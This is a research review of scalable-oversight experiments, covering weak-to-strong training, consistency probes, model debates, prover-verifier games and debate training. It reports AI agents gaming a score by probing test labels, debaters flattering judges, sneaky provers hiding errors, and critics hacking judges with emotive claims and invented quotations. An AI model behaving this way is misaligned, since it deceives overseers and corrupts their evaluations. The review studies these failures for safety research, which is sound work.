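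Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. They could easily learn to repeat their supervisors' mistakes, as the human simulator does. In the experiment, nothing in the large models' earlier training had taught them to imitate small models. The large models picked up some of the supervisor's errors, even before finishing one pass through the labels, but larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did. The experiment may therefore have made the human simulator unusually hard to learn.

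The other problem is that the answers may have appeared, at least indirectly, in the large models' training text. A superhuman system might have worked out things that nobody has written down, and these could be harder to elicit. To test whether earlier exposure to the answers explained the results, the researchers used an old image-recognition model to supervise a model trained on unlabeled images. The PGR was between about 40% and 60%, so exposure cannot be the full explanation.

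A reader in an online discussion suspected it still explained a lot, because showing the largest models a few examples with correct answers did nearly as well as training them on weak labels. Leike added that people are not small language models, which makes the experiment "more of a reasoning by analogy than actually a proof".

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits on the student's performance and found that they come mainly from the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be accurate on new questions and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Human raters who share a misconception don't meet these requirements, because they are confident in wrong answers.

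The students also had no reason to conceal anything. A model that fails to use its full ability poses a different problem from one that deliberately misleads its overseers, though Leike argued that solving the first problem would help greatly with the second. He reasoned that if developers could get full performance out of a monitoring model, it should catch a deceptive model of similar size, provided that misconduct is easier to detect than to commit. A model that puts all its ability into its task would also have none left for plotting. Leike conceded that such a model could still behave well almost always and act against its users in rare cases, which would barely change its average score.

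### From the worst case to an average

Both groups of experimenters linked their work to the vault problem but changed what counted as success. Burns, Ye and colleagues wrote that the original framed it "as a worst-case theoretical problem", whereas they treated it as an empirical one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues offered their setup as a general way to study such problems by experiment. EleutherAI kept the name *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* for its project on finding out what models have learned.

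| | The vault problem | Consistency probes | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of supervision | People whom a video can fool | None during training | A small model |
| Who knows the right answers | Nobody, in the cases that matter | The researchers | The researchers |
| Measure of success | Nobody can think of a counterexample | Average accuracy | Average share of a gap recovered |

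In the terms used for the earlier experiments, this is a redefinition, but there were good reasons for it. No experiment can cover every model that might exist, and an average lets researchers compare methods and notice improvements. Burns considered the average case a natural part of the full problem and thought solving it would be useful in itself.

But a reporter's average accuracy is a poor guide when a system is searching for the exceptions. Suppose a reporter catches 99% of the plans that fake the video. If the vault's system comes across 10,000 such plans, about 100 will get past the reporter. The system looks for plans that people will approve, and those 100 look as good to them as an honest plan. The 99% rate applies to plans drawn at random, but the system selects its plan for passing the check.

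### Automating the search for a higher score

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, continued both lines of work with stronger models in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later Anthropic project. Their training without human labels matched training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. They also trained a chat assistant without human supervision that outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision.

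Because PGR is a single number that a program can compute, AI systems can work on raising it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to do this. Each could propose ideas, run experiments and share results with the others. The supervisor and student were small, freely available models, and the main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The AI agents reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

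One of their methods, which scored 93%, combined the two lines of research. It ran CCS on the student's activations and compared the result with the supervisor's labels. It treated whichever end of the probe's scale matched most of those labels as "true", so it didn't need the correct answers to make that choice. The student then trained mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed. The method also adjusted the student to answer confidently and to give the same answer when the order of the two options was swapped.

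The 97% figure is generous because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained with many random starting values and kept the result that scored best. Others changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified such entries, and it calls human oversight of this kind of research essential.

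Transfer to other tasks is a better test. The agents' best method reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, about twice the human result on code. The second method the researchers tried scored 75% on mathematics but reduced performance on code. They also took a method that had scored 78% and tried it on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It predicted which answers people find more helpful half a percentage point better, a gain within the range of chance. They suspected that they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model, and they had tried only one method on it.

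Anthropic acknowledged that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, since most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automated researchers that used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce other alignment failures, such as deception, by raising scores on safety benchmarks. It described this work as comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The vault problem has no such benchmark, because the video has fooled the only people who could supply the correct answers.

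## Language models judging debates between stronger models

By 2023, language models could argue well enough to replace the human debaters in earlier experiments. Researchers could then run thousands of debates cheaply, usually with another language model as the judge. In most of these experiments, researchers did not train the debaters to win. They told a model which answer to defend, and some had it write several arguments and kept the most persuasive one. If lying is harder than refuting a lie (assumption 6), a judge who knows less or reasons less well than the debaters should choose the right answer more often after hearing them debate.

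### Hidden stories again

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes an early attempt. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that the New York University experiments had also used. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 2 read a passage, and each wrote one argument for a different answer. Neither saw the other's argument, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. A program checked every quotation against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that passed.

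Unlike most later studies, this one trained the debaters by reinforcement learning and also trained the judge on questions with known answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. More persuasive debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

The research plan behind the experiment also changed what "debate" meant. In the 2018 proposal, debaters narrow their dispute to one small point, and the judge decides only that point. In the new plan, the judge read all the arguments and weighed them together. The researchers expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take a great deal of effort to settle and others might be impossible. Later experiments with model debaters mostly kept this looser format.

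*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, reports a larger test on QuALITY's harder questions. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story, then one defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. They argued for three rounds, each writing at most 150 words per round. For each turn, a program generated 16 arguments and a model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge.

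| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89% (from an earlier study) |

Human judges were also more accurate when they were confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This matters because developers can discard low-confidence verdicts during training.

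To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If debaters A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance of winning. Models had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive models. The judge was therefore more accurate when two copies of a persuasive model debated each other. Persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

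This is the best evidence for assumption 6 from debates between language models, but it depends on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues pointed out that without one, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Their debaters had also gone through training that favours honesty, which may have made them poor liars. Irving and Askell had a similar worry about human experts.

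*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, by Anthony Fleming, repeated the experiment on a small scale, using the original code and about $60 of computing. It used GPT-4 Turbo in every role, asked 40 questions and did not select arguments for persuasiveness. The judge was right 40% of the time without help and 82.5% of the time after a debate, which is higher than the original 76% even though the original study selected persuasive arguments. Letting the judge ask questions lowered accuracy to 75%, whereas Fleming understood the original study to have found a slight benefit.

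Neither difference means much. With 40 questions, the margin of error around 82.5% is about 12 percentage points either way, and the drop to 75% is a difference of three questions. The replication supports the large gap between debate and no help, but it can't show whether selection or questioning matters.

### The choice of comparison

When one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the honest debater's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. A high win rate doesn't by itself show that debate favors the truth, because the judge may already have known the answer. If the honest debater wins 78% of the time but the judge alone would have been right 80% of the time, the debate made the judge less accurate.

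Comparing against a judge with no help corrects for this, but the size of the gain then depends on how easy the answers are to guess. Judges in the Anthropic and GPT-4 Turbo experiments reached similar accuracy, 77.7% and 76%. That was a gain over guessing of 28 points in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment but only about 11 in the Anthropic one, mainly because the unaided judge in the Anthropic experiment could already guess two answers in three.

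Consultancy is an easier comparison to beat. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with a right consultant) + ½ × (accuracy with a wrong consultant)

A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. In Fleming's replication, the judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% of the time when it defended the wrong one. The average is 65%, although Fleming's table mistakenly lists 57.5%. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 17.5 points, compared with its 42.5-point lead over judging without help.

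Consultancy imitates a worst case for human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which is more often than an ordinary assistant is wrong. Kenton and colleagues said consultancy was probably a weak baseline. They thought that if debate clearly outperformed a judge who simply answers the question, that would be strong evidence for it, particularly when the judge has everything needed to answer.

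### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison on nine tasks with 128 questions each, which took about five million calls to language models. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. Three tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last task had questions about images, which the judge could also see.

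On the tasks with hidden articles, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. Debate also beat consultancy on the five text tasks where everyone had the same information, but its results against a judge working alone were much weaker:

| Judge on the five text tasks with nothing hidden | Debate compared with answering alone |
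|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. With four judges tested, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. The pattern may mean that debate helps only when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Only two of the judges were in that range, and one of them improved significantly.

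To see how debates fail, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve concerned logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 concerned common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer, much as human debaters had done with "the iceberg".

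Assumption 6 requires both that an honest debater find the flaw in a lie and that the judge recognise it as a flaw. In the logic puzzles, the debaters often found the flaw, but the judge failed to recognise it. A verified quotation makes the judge's part easier, which is probably one reason hidden-text experiments produce better results. In a logic puzzle, the judge can check a refutation only by reasoning, which it might get wrong.

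Greater persuasiveness also helped less than in Khan's tournament. Every debater was more convincing when defending the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with persuasiveness on the tasks where nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from three rounds of debate over one, although in the 2018 theory extra turns let a weak judge settle harder questions.

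### Letting the debaters choose

All these experiments assigned one debater the wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues had suggested for early tests. They therefore don't show how often a model would choose to defend a lie.

Kenton and colleagues approximated a free choice by reusing their existing debates and consultancies. They took the debating model's choice to be the answer it gave when asked directly. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

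On the tasks where the consultant was right 84% of the time, a judge who always agreed would also be right 84% of the time without ever catching a mistake. The real judges behaved somewhat like this, accepting a consultant's choice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they caught far more wrong choices but also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy was higher with consultancy on the hidden-article tasks, and roughly equal on the other tasks for the strongest judge. Debate may still be preferable for training, since a judge who approves mistakes teaches a model to repeat them.

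The opponent in this version still had to attack even a correct answer. It would be useful to know how well judges do when the opponent can agree.

Another difficulty is that a model assigned to defend the answer that the experimenters count as false may believe that answer, in which case it isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate sincerity from correctness by using questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge whose character favoured the view opposite to its own, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend.

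The models tended to pick the side the judge would like. This is a bad sign for assumption 7, that honesty is each player's best strategy, because the models apparently treated flattery as a better one. In the debates, the judge had instructions to be objective, and models won more often when they defended their original view. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to those that models had written against their own view.

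Carro, Mester and colleagues took the win rates as support for the idea that lying is harder. The results do suggest that insincerity puts a debater at some disadvantage, though the judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' moral views. Even if sincerity does help a debater win, this would not show that truth does, because a model arguing sincerely for a mistaken belief would have the same advantage. If both debaters shared the mistake, neither would be likely to expose it.

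### Critics who may agree

Elasky and Nakasako stopped assigning sides because they did not want a method that trains models to deliberately argue for wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests an alternative on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

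Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is right 70% of the time. The researchers therefore scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions, using

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two scores. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, an average of 0.41.

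| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | How often the judge checked the solution itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
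| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and neither held for the last two, where the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection and take it on trust.

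The two conditions always occurred together in the five pairs, so it is unclear which matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and their rule needs testing on new models. The rule is still useful because a developer can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

In the three successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic. Debate in effect gave the judge the benefit of the critic's better judgment, making the judge less likely to approve wrong solutions. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Verdicts based only on the critic's first statement matched those reached after the full debate 94–99% of the time. When solutions are short and the judge can check them directly, further argument may not help once the critic has pointed out the flaw.

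Rebuttals from the proposer alone could mislead judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a related account by Elasky and Nakasako that added mathematics problems, reports that among less capable models, a full defence by the proposer led judges to agree wrongly much more often than debate did.

These results support a modest version of assumption 6, that a good critic can show a capable judge what is wrong with a bad solution. They don't show whether the same judges would recognize a false objection, because nobody told the critic to mislead. The August 2026 training experiment *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some reason for concern, since the critic appeared to learn to exploit the judge's blind spots more easily than to convince the judge of the truth.

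### Debaters who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest from debate. They gave expert-level questions to two strong models and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the new method, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depended on. After each exchange, either could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weak judge then read the transcript.

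| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the more accurate consultant | 64.6% |

Debate did no better on average than tossing a coin between the two debaters, which would score 50% because one of them was always right. The judge still scored much higher with debate than alone, but the gain came from having a long list of options reduced to two, not from the arguments. The judge did better when the same models made independent statements than when they contradicted each other.

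Accuracy varied widely around the average. GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges, picked the right answer in 64–69% of debates on one set of science questions. On the hardest set, drawn from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it was right in only about a third. If it was choosing between the two debaters' answers, as judges in the collaborative version almost always did, the wrong side won about two-thirds of the debates on that set.

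Collaboration raised accuracy, but judging contributed little to the gain. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. A developer who knew which model was usually more accurate could have done slightly better by taking its answers without any discussion.

Jiang and colleagues assumed that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, and suggested that dishonest models would threaten debate and collaboration similarly. That seems to understate the risk to collaboration. Competition in debate is meant to prevent the two models from settling on the same lie. If they did so in collaboration, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would reward it. The method does not involve Assumption 6, because neither model is trying to deceive. The results are more useful for combining the knowledge of honest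 models that make different mistakes, though even then collaboration's advantage over debate disappeared with more capable judges.

### A model in place of a person

Most of these experiments also replaced the 2018 proposal's human judge with a model. Khan's study allows a direct comparison because people and models judged the same kind of debate. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points for human judges and by 22 for the model judge. Consultancy had improved on no help by 18 points for the humans but only 6 for the model. Testing only the model would have correctly shown that debate was better, but would have overestimated its advantage for human judges.

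Testing debate with model judges can also understate how much it helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Debate made the human judges more accurate, while consultancy left their accuracy at about 50%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate did no better than consultancy.

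Results for other model judges varied. These figures are for models answering without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained the most from the debates but were still much less accurate than most of the models. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain from hearing them. Most of the human participants presumably didn't know these facts, and the debates may have helped them mainly by supplying them, even though the experiment hid no text from anyone. Carro and colleagues noted that the difficulty came from specialised content rather than long reasoning. The human result is therefore still closer to a case of an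 information gap than the experiment's design suggests.

To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false view of each subject. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched after a debate, with its accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% when given a true view and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% when given a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when given a false view. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these changes may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

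When judges discussed their verdicts in panels that used a single model, correct minorities switched to the majority's verdict more often than incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues suggested that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for this is weak, because the judges were conforming to a majority after the debate and none of them was trying to win with a lie. The pattern also reversed in panels that mixed models.

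*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had found a much closer match between people and models. The participants, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly to 60.0% with consultancy. A model judge reached 69.8% after the same kind of debate, and models instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5%.

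Rahman and colleagues saw the last figure as a sign that such models could supervise other AI systems. But a model that scores 78.5% while imitating people who score 70.1% is not imitating their judgment very closely. Its verdicts may be more accurate than theirs, but it may also be less useful for predicting which arguments would fool a person. Even judges with nearly identical scores, such as 70.1% and 69.8%, could be making different mistakes.

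Some of the models' failures may be due to unfamiliarity with judging. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models have far more practice answering questions than judging debates, and proposed training them as judges. They also found that asking weaker judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. They thought the judges might have followed their own poorer reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

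## Training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal was a training method, but most of the model debaters in later experiments were only instructed to debate, not trained to. Such a model still has habits from its earlier training, so its debates are little evidence of what it would learn if training rewarded lying more than honesty.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues selected the most persuasive of 16 arguments, which applies some pressure to win but can only find arguments that the model already writes. If one argument in a million contains a trick that fools the judge, a set of 16 will include it about once in 60,000 turns. Reinforcement learning makes a successful trick more likely each time it appears, and can develop the trick from weaker versions that each win slightly more often.

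### Self-play on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained to imitate human verdicts. Before that training, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

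The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then trained by arguing against copies of themselves. At each turn, a program sampled two speeches for the same side, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. Training then made the speech that led to higher confidence more likely, regardless of which answer was correct. The strength of the preference came from the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward modelling, with each speech's score set to seven times the judge's confidence. If the judge ended up 80% confident after speech A and 60% after speech B, the model learned to prefer A with a probability of about 80%.

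The fully trained debater won 67% of its rounds against other versions from the same training run, while the version that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the imitators. Training a consultant in the same way led the judge to side with it about half the time, up from 36%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

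Arnesen and colleagues also tried stronger versions of consultancy. These figures are averages over the whole training run:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate's advantage over a single consultant came mostly from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Replies seem to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after single-turn debates, in which neither side could respond to the other.

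Having an opponent affected what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitators. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this difference was barely significant, and almost all the quotes in their second speech repeated those in the first. The debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what impressed one particular judge.

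This is early evidence that having an opponent discourages judge hacking, which is winning the judge's approval by exploiting its mistakes rather than by being right. It doesn't show whether training leads to honest play, because one debater always had to defend the wrong answer. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. A stronger debater might find ways to exploit the judge that an 8B model cannot.

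### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained one model to play both an honest and a dishonest part. They wanted solutions to school mathematics problems that were legible, meaning that a reader could check them and would notice any mistake. The model writing the solutions, called the prover, had about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the verifier that checked them. Training alternated between two phases:

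1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from every earlier round.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

The next verifier learned from the sneaky solutions, so old tricks stopped working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then gave 9 × 5 as 36. In the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

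The researchers also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Those solutions had grown longer and, late in training, had become mostly unintelligible. Solutions from the helpful prover stayed as easy to check as the original model's, but its accuracy improved only half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. People became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

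Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging because developers can retrain a small model every round but not people. But the verifier learned from problems with known answers, so the method needs such answers or must rely on the skill carrying over from problems that have them. The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a tenth of its usual compute, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to check.

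The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the result clearly. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) developed this idea with a "translator" that turns a finished solution into a checkable one. A reader could then verify the answer, but the rewritten solution need not reflect how the first model reached that answer.

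### Training against a judge that does not learn

A fixed judge is easier to exploit than the verifier in these games, which kept learning from its mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, with no opponent, to satisfy a judge that had no answer key. The share of solutions the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy slightly and did not inflate the judge's approval.

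Adding more judges may not help much. After training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the model's answer before training.

A 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues added an opponent. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. A weaker model then judged the solution. Because the proposer chose its own answer, the experiment could show whether training changed the answers it gave, which experiments with assigned sides cannot do. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses the experiment as concurrent work.

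Training on the weaker judge's verdicts improved the proposer's accuracy in mathematics to a level between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on known answers. Meanwhile, the critic learned to hack the judge by using emotive language to call solutions incomplete and inadequate, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version, it learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

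The proposer could still improve because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic has persuaded the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions receive no reward, but their average reward is four times that of wrong ones. The proposer stops learning mathematics from the verdicts only when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

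These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The Google DeepMind team also pointed out that the model could solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, and some of the improvement may come from learning to work within that limit.

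### A critic that keeps the judge accurate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a larger experiment on harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique of it. Both could reason privately before writing. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It gave eight separate verdicts, so if six favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

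In the baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. The researchers also trained Alice on the known answers to estimate an upper limit on performance. They otherwise used those answers only to measure the results.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held, having levelled off about 40% of the way through training |
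| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, but accuracy did not fall afterwards. That matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

In the baseline, Alice learned to add comments that imitated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

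To track judge hacking, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 80% and the coefficient is 0.52. If Alice then learns to be more convincing and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 72%, but the coefficient falls to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with Bob.

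The delay in hacking may be due partly to slower learning, not entirely to Bob. To keep debate training stable, the researchers updated the model in steps a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

A further test suggests that the arguments did help. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest without Bob, more slowly with him, and most slowly when Alice could also reply to his critique. With her reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the ordinary judge with Bob. The ordinary judge had not benefited from a reply, probably because its verdicts were already holding up.

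Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In the Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The team also cites Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of several samples and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. A critic that only follows a prompt may be good enough until the proposer learns to get around it, and selecting from a few samples may not optimise the proposer enough for that to happen.

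### Judge hacking as the default

The stable results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. According to the team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless something restricts the players. Word limits have a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

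Despite the limits, Bob still made dishonest arguments. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same way when his prompt told him only to attack. Some of his critiques identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning. In others, he quibbled about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, or insisted in capital letters that the solution was catastrophically wrong. He routinely invented quotations when arguing before the weakened judge.

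The researchers then used the known answers to train Bob on a fixed set of solutions. When they rewarded him for identifying whether a solution was correct, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So Bob learned to recognise the truth more easily than to convince the judge of it. This counts against assumption 6, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with this judge.

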